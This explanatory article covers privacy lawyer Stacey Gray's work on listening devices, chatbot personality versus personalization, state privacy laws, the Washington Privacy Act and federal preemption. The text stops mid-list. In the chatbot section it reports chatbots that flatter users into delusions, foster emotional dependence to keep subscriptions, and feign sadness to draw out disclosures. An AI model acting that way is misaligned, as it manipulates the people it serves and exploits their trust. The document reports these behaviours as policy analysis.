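# Stacey Gray on US state privacy and AI legislation

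## Stacey Gray's career and her work on listening devices and chatbots

Stacey Gray is an American privacy lawyer and the senior director of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Her publications since 2015 cover connected devices, online advertising, location data, privacy legislation and, most recently, chatbots. Most of them explain to lawmakers and companies how a technology handles personal data and which existing laws apply.

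Gray finished a biology degree at the University of Florida in 2010 and graduated from Georgetown University Law Center in 2015. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), she worked on privacy-related civil rights litigation as a law student, both as a clerk for the firm Victor M. Glasberg & Associates and in the civil rights division of the Institute for Public Representation. In October 2015, FPF published her paper on tracking one person across several devices.

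In April 2016 Gray was a legal and policy fellow at FPF, and she then became policy counsel. By April 2020 she was senior counsel, the title she gave in her testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020). She still held that post in December 2021, when she testified to the Senate Finance Committee about data brokers, businesses that trade in data on people they have no direct relationship with (FPF, *FPF's Stacey Gray Testifies Before Senate Finance Committee Regarding Data Brokers*). She then led FPF's work on federal and state privacy bills, first as director of legislative research and analysis (The Org, *Stacey Gray*) and by about 2024 as senior director for U.S. policy (International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Stacey Gray*). By September 2025 she had moved to work on artificial intelligence.

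Tatiana Rice, who was deputy director for U.S. legislation in October 2024, now leads the legislation team as senior director. Much of FPF's recent work on state AI bills therefore comes from Rice and her colleagues rather than Gray.

### The Future of Privacy Forum and its funding

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a nonprofit that companies pay to join. Christopher Wolf, a privacy attorney, founded it in 2008, and Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer of AOL and of the advertising company DoubleClick, runs it. Polonetsky counted more than 150 supporting companies in his Senate testimony, *Consumer Perspectives* (2019). FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 220 member organizations.

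The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) charges companies $35,000 for a seat on its advisory board and $100,000 or more for the top tier, according to its price list. Start-ups and nonprofits can join for $15,000. Board members get detailed tracking of state and federal privacy bills. Top-tier members can also consult FPF staff about internal programs or product reviews and get strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also fund FPF's work on student privacy, and the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund a research network on privacy-preserving data sharing. The founding council of Gray's AI center, which FPF launched in 2024, has members from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as academics, regulators and a Connecticut state senator.

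The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) states that it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills," which is a narrower promise than neutrality. FPF describes its public voice in its annual report as "balanced, technology-optimistic," and the headline of its 2021 announcement described Gray as urging Congress to pass a federal privacy law. FPF's paying members have a stake in the questions it analyzes most, such as who may sue a company and how many different laws that company must follow, though this is not evidence that a given FPF analysis is wrong.

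### Four legal terms

The United States has no single federal law for personal data in private hands. Congress has instead protected data only in certain sectors. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers records that hospitals and insurers hold, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers data that online services collect from children under 13, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers school records. These laws mostly don't cover data from a smart speaker in an adult's kitchen. At the federal level, that leaves Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursue unfair or deceptive business practices.

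A comprehensive privacy law sets baseline rules for personal data across most of the private economy. By FPF's count, 23 states have one. If Congress passed a federal version, it would have to decide whether to preempt, or displace, state law and whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator. Illinois included that right in its biometric data law, and companies there face frequent lawsuits, while Texas left enforcement of its own biometric law to the state attorney general.

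### "Always On" and the three kinds of microphone

In February 2015 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained to the FTC that Samsung's smart television was "always on" and broke federal wiretapping law. Users had noticed a warning in Samsung's privacy policy that voice search might capture sensitive conversations and send them to a third party. Samsung replied that the television transmitted speech only after someone pressed a button on the remote. Critics raised the same concern about Hello Barbie, a Wi-Fi-connected talking doll.

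Gray's *Always On* (2016) argues that its title accurately describes few listening devices. The paper, which FPF produced with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, groups the devices by what triggers them to transmit sound.

In a manually activated device, such as the Samsung set or Hello Barbie, the microphone is inactive until someone presses a button or flips a switch. The device then records and sends the audio to an outside service that turns speech into text. Recording ends when the user lets go, or automatically. The privacy problem is mostly that users may not expect the microphone, since few people buy a television or a doll for that feature. Gray therefore recommends clear notice and, in many cases, asking the user to opt in. She cites Samsung, which shipped its sets with the speech feature off, and the lights in Hello Barbie's necklace, which show by color and pattern whether the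 doll is listening or transmitting.

A speech-activated device, such as the Amazon Echo or an iPhone that responds to "Hey, Siri," processes sound all the time but sends none of it until it detects a wake phrase. Manufacturers made this practical from about 2008 by adding low-power processors that could analyze sensor data without draining the battery. The processor stores a few seconds of sound, checks it for the phrase, and then records over it. Gray suggests giving these devices a physical switch that disables the microphone, explaining plainly when audio leaves the device, and letting users delete all their recordings at once.

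Gray reserves the term "always on" for devices that transmit continuously, such as home security cameras and baby monitors. They need notice and consent to match the larger amount of data, visible signs that alert passersby, and, on video cameras, an option to turn the sound off. A mute button would make little sense on a baby monitor. The Kapture, a wristband, fits the group awkwardly. It constantly records over a 60-second buffer so that its wearer can save something already said. This is technically close to what an Echo does while it waits for its wake word, except that the Echo doesn't let its user save the earlier audio.

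Gray does not assign a statute to each category, because the law also depends on who is speaking, where, and what the company does with the voice. Wiretap law matters most for continuous recording. The federal Wiretap Act requires the consent of at least one party to a conversation. If a camera records a babysitter and a friend talking while the owner is out, the owner is not a party, so the recording may lack even that one consent. Gray lists twelve states, including California, Florida, Illinois and Washington, that require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, though the laws of Connecticut and Nevada cover only telephone calls. Courts sometimes infer consent from the circumstances, which is one reason a visible recording light has legal value.

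Biometric law depends on a different distinction, between speech recognition and voice recognition. Speech recognition converts spoken words into text, while voice recognition identifies the speaker from the characteristics of the voice. The statutes in Illinois and Texas strictly limit the commercial use of biometric data, and Facebook, Google and Shutterfly had already faced suits under the Illinois law over facial recognition. Most voice products in 2016 did not identify speakers, so Gray advised companies to think hard before adding the feature. In a hospital, HIPAA applies to recordings of patients' health information regardless of the type of microphone used.

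When a family eats dinner near an Amazon Echo, its microphone picks up the whole conversation. A chip in the device compares each few seconds of sound with the word "Alexa" and then overwrites them, without sending any audio out of the room. When someone says "Alexa" and asks for the weather, the device streams audio to Amazon, whose servers work out the words, and stops a short time later. Amazon keeps the clip with the customer's account until the customer deletes it. Keeping the clip helps the service adapt to that person's accent.

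The legal position changes at the moment of transmission. The Fourth Amendment gives the home its strongest protection against government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose much of their constitutional privacy in information they share with a company. Gray expected courts to have trouble reconciling the two, and thought the line between local and external processing would matter more until they did. (In 2018 the Supreme Court did narrow the doctrine, for cell phone location records.)

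The weak point in the example is the wake phrase. In March 2016 a radio segment about the Echo set off the devices in listeners' homes, which Gray mentions in a footnote as a humorous inconvenience. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took it more seriously. Stanley (2017), in *The Privacy Threat From Always-On Microphones Like the Amazon Echo*, points out that an Echo could mistake "a Lexus in a way" for its own name, and concludes that owners do not fully control what audio reaches the company. His broader objection is that only software separates a device that waits from one that transmits, and customers must trust that software without being able to inspect it. Hackers can alter it, executives can lie about it, and a government might order a company to turn the microphone on.

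This objection challenges the basis of Gray's categories, which describe how a device behaves when it works as designed. She calls worries about hacking reasonable but leaves them outside the paper's scope. Gray and Stanley both favor deletion rights, indicator lights, hardware switches and local processing where it is feasible, and Stanley calls the FPF report "helpful." They differ over who should act. Gray addresses manufacturers and presents good practice as a way to win consumers' trust. Stanley wants Congress to set precise standards for government access, possibly stricter than a warrant, and wants the third-party doctrine abolished. A murder case in Arkansas prompted the ACLU article. Police had served Amazon with a warrant for a suspect's Echo recordings and had already obtained data from his water meter without one. On that evidence, Stanley has the stronger argument about police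 access, because voluntary design practices don't bind prosecutors once the recordings exist.

In August 2016, FPF filed the paper in response to the FTC's request for public comments on smart televisions, as it noted in *Always On* (2016). A year later, FPF published an unsigned infographic, *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices*. It renames the middle category "always ready" and adds a second question, about what kind of data the device sends. Some devices transmit full audio, while others analyze sound locally and report only a pattern, as when a city sensor alerts police to a gunshot. The second question matters because nearly all devices produce metadata, such as the times of use, which can reveal a person's routine, including when they are at home, even if the device keeps their words private. Metadata also has less legal protection than the recordings themselves.

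### "Personality vs. Personalization"

Nine years later, Gray applied the same method to chatbots. People in policy debates were using "personalization" both for a chatbot that remembers its user and for one with a character of its own. Gray and Daniel Berrick, senior policy counsel for artificial intelligence at FPF, proposed separating the two in *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025).

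Personalization, in their definition, covers features that adapt a system to an individual's preferences, behavior, history or context. Personality means human-like traits, such as a tone of voice, a sense of humor and sometimes a backstory. One of their examples of personalization is Meta AI, which suggests an omelette for breakfast, learns that the user is vegan, and accounts for that in later recipes. For personality, they cite the voices OpenAI offers for ChatGPT, including one that is "cheerful and candid" and another that is "composed and direct." A new user can choose any of those voices before the company knows anything about them, whereas the vegan recipes require stored information about the user.

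Personalization and personality use different data. Personalization can draw on a user's instructions, the conversation so far, long-term memory that the system searches when it needs a detail, or further training of the model. Depending on the service, this information may include names, addresses, payment details and preferences, as well as guesses, such as inferring from where someone lives that they have a low income. Personality comes mainly from the developer, through training data, fine-tuning and written instructions to the model. It needs no information about the user, although a company may add some, for instance by giving a chatbot an English accent when the user's IP address is in London.

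Berrick and Gray thought the cost of processing long conversation histories might hold personalization back, but companies have gone ahead with it. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) lists a Google feature from that year that connects the Gemini assistant to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, views the trend more favorably than Berrick and Gray do.

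The privacy risks grow with that access. People tell a responsive chatbot intimate things, and criminals and police may seek the records. Deletion may be incomplete, especially if the company has used the data to train a model. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may take screenshots of a user's browser to fill a shopping cart, capturing far more than the purchase. It may also disclose information in the wrong setting, such as by mentioning someone's health in a message to a colleague. Berrick and Gray give these as examples and do not measure how often they occur. Separate research supports part of their account. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that personalization requires extensive data collection and can amplify harmful stereotypes when demographic attributes drive the recommendations.

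A chatbot's personality also creates a privacy risk, though less directly. Users let down their guard with a chatbot that seems to care, and they disclose more. The other dangers of personality are psychological. Berrick and Gray describe flattery that feeds delusions, and emotional dependence that can keep a lonely customer paying for a subscription.

The paper then applies its distinction between personalization and personality to the law. Personalization falls under privacy statutes. The text of a conversation will almost always count as personal information, and rights to see, correct and delete it probably extend to whatever the system has "remembered." Chats about health, religion or sexuality may contain sensitive data, for which many state laws require consent in advance. Early cases about personality have instead relied on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In *Garcia v. Character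 Technologies*, the plaintiff sued over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed a romantic attachment to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the negligence and product liability claims proceed, but left open whether free speech protections might later defeat them.

State legislators had begun to make a similar distinction. A 2025 Utah law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what people type to target advertising and, generally, from selling their health information. New York regulated the relationship between user and chatbot, requiring operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. These rules address different harms, since Utah's limits on advertising and sales would not help a teenager who has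 fallen in love with a chatbot, and New York's reminders would not stop a company from selling transcripts. New York and California each passed a second, broader chatbot law in 2026.

Berrick and Gray recommend different safeguards for personalization and personality. For personalization, they suggest limiting data collection and retention, processing data on the user's own device, and testing whether a "deleted" memory is gone and not just suppressed. For personality, they suggest telling users that the system has no feelings, perhaps removing the word "I" from its replies, having it push back against harmful beliefs, and limiting the time minors spend with it.

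In *Always On*, Gray likewise takes a phrase that alarms people, separates the technologies it covers by how they work, and only then asks which rules fit. Groups that distrust industry also reason this way. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), while arguing for safeguards against AI harms, warned that lumping new systems together with older ones whose harms are well documented makes every bill look like a referendum on technological progress.

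Berrick and Gray acknowledge that the method is weakest where a harm needs both features at once. A chatbot's memory of past conversations can convince a user that it understands and cares, which makes its flattery more dangerous. Acting sad when the user holds back can also get the user to reveal more for it to remember. They expect the two features to become even harder to separate. A new companion app might ask to connect to a customer's social media accounts and then generate a character with matching political views. That character would be a personality by their definition, but also a set of stored inferences about the customer, which the customer could have the right to access and delete.

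## How state privacy laws work, and Gray's defence of the Washington model

State comprehensive privacy laws give users the rights to see and delete what a chatbot has stored about them. California passed the first, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018. The others follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Gray defended in 2020 but that Washington's legislature never passed.

Gray's colleague Jordan Francis wrote FPF's guide to these laws and published the first version in November 2024. In the second version, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Francis (2025) estimates that laws of the Washington type cover 108 million Americans and California's covers 39 million. The footnotes cite Gray's 2020 comparison of the Washington bill with other laws and a 2023 survey of opt-out signals that she wrote with Samuel Adams.

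### The parts of a state privacy law

Most duties in a Washington-type law fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a cloud host that follows the controller's instructions, has fewer duties. The law typically applies to a company that handles the data of at least 100,000 state residents, or of 25,000 if it earns a set share of its revenue from selling data. Texas and Nebraska do not use these thresholds and exempt small businesses instead. Nearly every law exempts government bodies, and many exempt nonprofits and universities.

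Personal data means any information that a company could reasonably link to an identifiable person. Outside California, the laws generally don't cover data about people as employees or business contacts. They also exclude publicly available information, to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. Pseudonymous data, such as a browsing history filed under a code number whose key the company stores elsewhere, is partly exempt, so the company usually doesn't have to let anyone see, correct or delete it.

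For other personal data, consumers can ask for access, correction, deletion and a portable copy. They can also opt out of its sale, its use in targeted advertising, and its use in profiling for certain important decisions. How much the right to opt out of sale covers depends on how the state defines a sale. Virginia requires payment in money, while Colorado also counts "other valuable consideration," which would cover a website that trades its visitors' data for free software. Twelve of the nineteen states in Francis's guide require companies to honor an automatic opt-out signal from the user's browser, so users don't have to opt out one site at a time.

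Companies need consent before they process sensitive data, which reverses the default for other data. Sensitive data usually includes race, religion, health, sexual orientation, immigration status, biometric identifiers, data from a known child, and a person's location to within 1,750 feet. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. California instead lets people tell a business to limit its use of such data after the fact. Iowa and Utah don't require opt-in consent either, according to ITIF's *The State of Privacy*, which compares 21 state laws.

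Some duties apply whether or not a consumer does anything. A controller must secure the data, publish a privacy notice and, in most states, collect only what it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed. Because the controller writes the disclosure, this last rule restricts it less than it might seem to. Maryland's law is stricter and limits collection to what is reasonably needed for the product or service the consumer requested.

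A company must also write a risk assessment before it sells data, targets advertising, processes sensitive data or carries out risky profiling. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing, including those to the company, against the risks to individuals that remain after safeguards.

Only the state attorney general can enforce a Washington-type law, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation in most states. Many of these laws give companies a cure period, often 30 or 60 days, to fix a violation and avoid a suit. In eight of the nineteen states, the attorney general must offer one, and the requirement never expires. In California, a dedicated privacy agency shares enforcement with the attorney general, and individuals have a private right of action only over data breaches.

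### The profiling opt-out

These laws cover automated decisions by giving people the right to opt out of profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will pay the rent. The right applies when the profiling contributes to a decision with "legal or similarly significant effects," a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. State laws usually define it as the provision or denial of lending, housing, insurance, education, employment, health care, criminal justice or essential goods and services. Legislators have since borrowed this language for AI bills.

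In some states, people can opt out only if the decision is also "solely automated." Suppose a landlord's software scores rental applicants and a manager approves or rejects each one after a glance at the score. The landlord can argue that a human made the decision, so the applicants can't opt out. As Francis points out, it is debatable how little human involvement makes a decision solely automated, and the uncertainty may affect whether companies put a person in the process. Colorado's privacy regulations address this by setting different duties for solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved processing. Connecticut removed the word "solely" effective July 2026, and Delaware will do the same in January 2027.

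Exemptions elsewhere in the law narrow the right further. Lending is on the list of important decisions, but fourteen of the nineteen laws exempt financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Employment is also on the list, but the usual definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. In many states, the opt-out may therefore not cover a bank's credit model or an employer's résumé screener. ITIF notes that Iowa and Utah have no profiling opt-out. California covers automated decisions in separate regulations.

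An opt-out is also of little use unless the applicant knows about the scoring and objects early, and it does not by itself entitle anyone to an explanation of a rejection. Minnesota therefore added a right to contest an adverse profiling decision. Connecticut and Vermont adopted a narrower version, parts of which apply only to housing.

Delaware's amended law instead regulates any "report" of personal data that a company passes to someone else for use in a consequential decision, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains. The recipient must agree by contract to notify the person of an adverse result, describe the data behind it and offer a human review where technically feasible. These duties protect residents in general, including job applicants. In *Delaware's Privacy Law is About to Expand*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips told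 employers to expect the duties to cover AI résumé screeners and interview scoring tools.

### The dispute over the Washington Privacy Act

State Senator Reuven Carlyle first introduced the Washington Privacy Act in 2019, with strong support from Microsoft. When a revised version appeared the following January, the Future of Privacy Forum (2020) published an analysis in which Polonetsky called the bill the most comprehensive state privacy legislation yet proposed. In February, after the state senate dropped the idea of a private right of action, Gray and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who led FPF's work on European and global privacy law, defended the bill.

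In *Close to the Finish Line*, Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna asked whether skeptical lawmakers were "letting the perfect be the enemy of the good." They did not formally endorse the bill, but they plainly argued for passing it. Joseph Jerome, who had worked on the bill as a privacy advocate, recalls in *A Post-Mortem on State Privacy Legislation* (2021) that FPF and Consumer Reports were among its champions that year.

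Their main argument was that requiring opt-in consent for sensitive data would let Washington immediately stop apps from sharing people's locations without permission. The state could also stop companies such as Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool, from identifying people who had never agreed to it. At the time, Washington had no general rules on collecting personal information, apart from its ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and California's law had no special protection for sensitive data.

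Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna were more cautious in defending enforcement by the attorney general alone. The GDPR lets individuals sue, but European law had no equivalent of the large American class action, in which lawyers work for a share of the winnings. European companies had also been subject to privacy rules since 1995, long before the GDPR brought in its heaviest fines. Washington lawmakers feared that class actions would hurt legitimate businesses, and doubted that even a very large settlement would pay each victim much. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna suggested that Washington could allow private suits later or find some other compromise.

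They added that the attorney general's fines could match or exceed the GDPR's cap of 4% of a company's global revenue. If a company with global revenue of $10 billion shared the locations of 100,000 Washington residents without consent, the maximum fine would be $750 million, at $7,500 per resident, compared with $400 million under the GDPR. For a company of this size, Washington's maximum would exceed the GDPR's once about 53,000 residents were affected.

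The company could pay less than either number, because both are based on a court counting each resident as a separate violation and charging the full amount for every one. The attorney general would also have to discover the practice, prove the case and decide not to settle for less. California's experience suggested that this might happen rarely. In comments that the California Attorney General (2020) collected that March, Consumer Reports recalled the office saying it could bring only a few privacy cases a year, for a state of 40 million people.

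The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named FPF in its reply and rejected the claim that the bill was stronger than California's law or comparable to the GDPR. It called the bill a "weak, token effort." EFF argued that the definition of a sale missed most commercial data sharing, since companies usually trade data for services rather than cash. The exemption for pseudonymous data would have covered, for example, a full location history filed under a code instead of a name. Companies could have kept their risk assessments secret, and the bill would have overridden local privacy rules such as Seattle's protections for broadband customers. EFF also considered the profiling opt-out too narrow because it applied only to important decisions, and companies profile people for many other purposes.

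Each side was partly right about what the two measures contained. In early 2020, California's law did not require consent for sensitive data or risk assessments, and it gave people no right to correct errors. The Washington bill included all three protections. EFF was right that California defined personal information more broadly, to include data about households and devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* also commended the state for addressing access, deletion and reasonable security.

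EFF's strongest point was that an attorney general with a small staff will pursue only large patterns of violations, so a person with an individual complaint has nowhere to go. People can sue over a defective product or a car accident without waiting for the state, and EFF saw no reason to treat privacy differently. This argument works less well as a defense of California's law, which doesn't let people sue over most privacy violations either. But it does answer the point about fines, because a high maximum fine deters few companies if they don't expect a case. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna's worry about class actions was fair, but there were ways to address it without banning private suits, such as letting individuals sue for a court order to stop a practice, without damages. Jerome criticizes other advocates for refusing that compromise.

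### From a failed bill to 23 states

On February 28, 2020, a committee of the Washington House voted to remove the ban on private suits. The House and Senate never agreed on the issue, and the bill died that year and again in 2021. By then, a version of it had reached Virginia. According to Jerome, lawmakers there received a copy that Amazon and Microsoft both supported, and passed it within months. The senator who sponsored it had not consulted any privacy groups.

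Virginia's law offers little support for Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna's argument. Jerome writes that it classed biometric information as sensitive but excluded facial recognition, so it would not have stopped Clearview AI. Press reports put the attorney general's enforcement budget at $400,000, which Jerome estimated would pay for two junior lawyers and two investigations a year. But holding out against Carlyle's bill in Washington also had drawbacks. Jerome thought companies got a better deal in Virginia than Carlyle would have given them, and Washington's residents still had no comprehensive law.

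Colorado passed a stronger version later in 2021, after its attorney general withheld support until the bill gave the office more power to write rules. Connecticut followed, and Montana, Delaware, Oregon, Texas and other states did so in 2023. Francis suggests that California's law changed too often to serve as a model because voters, legislators and regulators kept revising it. He also cites reporting on coordinated industry lobbying for the Washington version.

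By June 2024, nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws. No state passed one in 2025, but nine amended theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape* (2025). Four more states passed laws in 2026. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that these take effect on January 1, 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, May 1, 2027 in Alabama, and January 1, 2028 in Vermont. All four generally follow Virginia's approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

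That makes 23 by FPF's count. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24, most likely because it includes Florida. Most of Florida's law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also run a large app store, sell smart speakers or earn most of their revenue from online advertising. FPF considers that too narrow to call comprehensive.

Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna's last argument, that a state could pass an imperfect law and improve it later, has held up best. They pointed out in 2020 that California had already amended its law at least eight times, and more than half of the 23 states have now amended theirs. In Connecticut, for example, the attorney general recommended narrowing the exemptions for whole organizations in a report on the first six months of enforcement. In 2025 the legislature did so for financial companies, and it also banned targeted advertising to anyone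 under 18 and the sale of their data. Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz (2026), in *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High Risk Activities*, list further significant amendments in Virginia, Maryland and Connecticut in 2026.

Delaware's governor signed the latest major revision on September 2, 2026. Besides the new rules on profiling, it bars companies from selling sensitive data unless the consumer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the law's threshold will fall from 35,000 residents to 10,000, although the Delaware General Assembly's official synopsis in *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) gives 15,000. EPIC, which testified for the bill, describes it in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) as part of a trend of states strengthening their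 existing laws.

Public enforcement has also grown, though without the immediate effect that Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna hoped for. State regulators formed a consortium in April 2025, and it had ten member states by October, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement*. That September, California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly investigated whether companies were honoring browser opt-out signals. A consortium can let several small offices share the cost of such a case, but it still chooses which cases to bring.

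The laws have changed least on private suits. In December 2025, none of the eighteen Washington-type laws gave consumers a private right of action. New Jersey's law, enacted in January 2024, omitted a few words from the usual clause barring private suits. Industry groups objected that the omission might let people sue, but Governor Phil Murphy issued a statement saying it did not.

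## Gray's case for a federal privacy law and the dispute over overriding state law

Within weeks of defending the Washington bill, Gray asked Congress for a single national privacy law. She made the case to Senate committees in April 2020 and December 2021. In 2022 she argued that a House bill offered more protection than the California law it would have replaced, taking a side in a long dispute over whether federal privacy law should override state law.

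### Location data and COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted phone location data to trace the contacts of infected people and to see whether the public was staying at home. In her April testimony, Gray said the first question was whether the data was suited to these purposes. Cell tower records were probably too coarse for tracing contacts, although they could show how whole populations moved. App data could miss people who were old, poor or without a smartphone. Gray cited a city's pothole-reporting app that recorded more potholes in wealthier neighborhoods because residents there had downloaded it more often.

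Where the data was useful, Gray wanted to limit both what it was used for and how long it was used. In her view, health officials should decide what they were trying to achieve and then receive only the data they needed for it, not large files of people's movements to find uses for afterward. Because governments find it hard to give up emergency practices, she told organizations to plan their exit at the start.

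In written answers to senators dated April 15, Gray applied these limits to contact tracing. She favored a system in which nearby phones exchange changing codes over Bluetooth, so nobody has to collect their owners' location histories. She said an agency that wanted to keep data after the pandemic should explain why, or delete the individual records and keep only statistics.

Gray called the choice between privacy and effectiveness a "false trade-off," but she qualified this in her answers. Adding random noise to a dataset protects the people in it but can also hide the discrimination a researcher is looking for. Her claim holds for contact tracing and population trends, where less revealing data is enough, but not for every kind of research.

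Senator Edward Markey asked whether the public should know what data the government was using. Gray said it should, and described a "concerning trend" of agencies buying supposedly anonymous location data or demanding it as a condition of local permits. Such data can often be traced to a particular person, because few people share both a home and a workplace. People who give an app their location for a weather forecast do not expect the government to use it to build a record of their movements.

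Gray argued more broadly that, without a general federal privacy law, data such as fitness tracker readings had little legal protection. American companies were unsure what they could share, while European regulators, who already had a general privacy law to interpret, issued guidance within weeks. Gray documented that guidance but did not show whether it helped Europe control the virus.

Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked what problems a patchwork of state laws might cause. Gray answered that one state might allow scientific research freely, another might require each person's consent, and a third might require approval from an ethics board. A company with data from millions of devices might not know which state each device was in, and therefore which rule to follow. Only California had a comprehensive law at the time, but Gray's prediction has come partly true, since later state laws differ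 on basic terms such as what counts as a sale.

Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about Privacy for America, an advertising industry proposal that included broad preemption of state law. Gray did not answer that question or several others, so it is unclear from her answers how much state law she thought a federal law should override in 2020.

### Data brokers and the limits of consent

In December 2021 Gray testified about data brokers to a Senate Finance subcommittee, noting that the views were her own. California's registry then listed 490 brokers and Vermont's listed 170. Gray (2021) explained in *Promoting Competition, Growth, and Privacy Protection in the Technology Sector* that data brokers do very different things. Some sell lists of likely customers to advertisers, some help banks detect fraud, and others sell home addresses and court records to anyone who searches for a name. The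 risk also depends on the buyer. A repair shop might use a list of motorcycle enthusiasts to mail discounts, while an insurer might use the same list to identify risky customers.

A customer who dislikes how a store uses data can complain or close the account, but has probably never heard of the broker that bought the store's records. A right to opt out is little help, because using it fully would mean finding hundreds of companies and writing to each one. Requiring brokers to get consent in advance is also difficult, because they often have no practical way to ask for it.

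Gray concluded that "choice cannot be the sole safeguard in consumer privacy rules." Some uses of data are so harmful that the law should forbid them even when a person agrees. Others are valuable enough to allow without individual consent, such as independent research into how social media affects mental health. For these cases she listed other tools:

- limits on what companies collect
- transparency and accountability
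- risk assessments and audits
- limits on the use of sensitive data
- limits on high-risk automated processing for important decisions about people's lives

Credit scoring shows why the last of these matters. Some companies use rent and utility payments to predict whether a person will repay a loan, which can help people who have never borrowed. Predictions based on browsing history or social media raise more concern about bias and accuracy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports, applies when a lender uses such a score to decide whether an individual qualifies for a loan. It may not apply when the score describes a household or helps a company find potential customers.

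This argument also exposes a weakness in the state laws Gray had defended. They rely heavily on opt-outs, which work badly against a company the consumer has never heard of. California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, later reduced the number of requests a person must make by creating a single deletion request that goes to every registered broker. A broker that ignores the registration rule will not receive it.

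Gray's first recommendation was a comprehensive federal law covering both brokers and the companies that deal with consumers directly. Until Congress passed one, she said, it could create a national broker registry, restrict police purchases of data, regulate facial recognition or update the FCRA. She also asked that the FTC get more money and staff, its own privacy bureau, and the power to fine companies. She wanted any new law to allow research in the public interest, including research into discrimination.

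### How preemption clauses work

Under the Constitution, a federal law always overrides a state law that directly conflicts with it. Congress decides which other state laws, if any, the federal law overrides. In June 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)'s *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws* surveyed twelve federal laws passed between 1968 and 2003 to see what Congress had chosen. The post is credited to "FPF staff," but FPF lists it and a companion post on Gray's author page, so she probably wrote or co-wrote both.

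The survey found that preemption is rarely all or nothing. The Cable Act overrides almost all state law in its field. COPPA, the children's privacy law, blocks only state liability that is inconsistent with it, and the FTC has argued in court that states may still protect teenagers. The FCRA overrides state law on particular subjects. It also defines "firm offer of credit or insurance," and states must use that definition even in laws that go further than the federal one.

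The post suggests that Congress preempts more state law when the country agrees on what is harmful, when the federal rules are detailed, when businesses operate nationally, and when companies cannot easily tell which state a person is in. Its best example is spam versus telemarketing. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, and the federal law on commercial email overrides most state rules. When Congress passed the telemarketing law in 1991, a company could usually tell a person's state from their home phone number. Congress let states add their own restrictions, and Texas created a do-not-call list for businesses.

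These reasons fit the laws, but FPF inferred them from the results, and it suggests in the post that the congressional record be studied next. The location argument has also weakened. Companies that could not sort their customers by state in 2020 now have to follow rules that differ by state, and many estimate a visitor's location from an internet address.

The companion post, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Preemption through the Lens of Existing State Privacy Laws*, warns that a broad preemption clause could remove state laws Congress never meant to touch. For example, every state bans deceptive business practices and can use that ban to sue a company that lies about selling its customers' data. A federal law that overrode every state rule "relating to" data privacy might end such a suit. Congress can prevent this with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive.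 FPF suggested that Congress could expressly preserve older, narrow laws, such as those on library records, and advised it to take extra care over the effect on comprehensive laws such as California's.

### The ADPPA and California's law

In another FPF analysis, *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws* (January 2020), Swire and Sanderson saw signs that the two parties were getting closer to a federal bill. The parties came closest with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. The bill would have overridden most state comprehensive privacy laws, and California's leaders objected.

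Gray (2022) answered them the next day in *The Bipartisan House Privacy Bill Would Surpass State Protections*. She wrote that a federal law had to protect Californians at least as well as their own law did. A weaker law would be unfair to them and would fail, because California had the largest group of House Democrats. She considered the ADPPA "significantly stronger" than the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) "in nearly every way." Voters had passed the CPRA in 2020 to strengthen the state's original privacy law.

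Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind that ballot measure, published a provision-by-provision reply. The main differences between the two measures were these:
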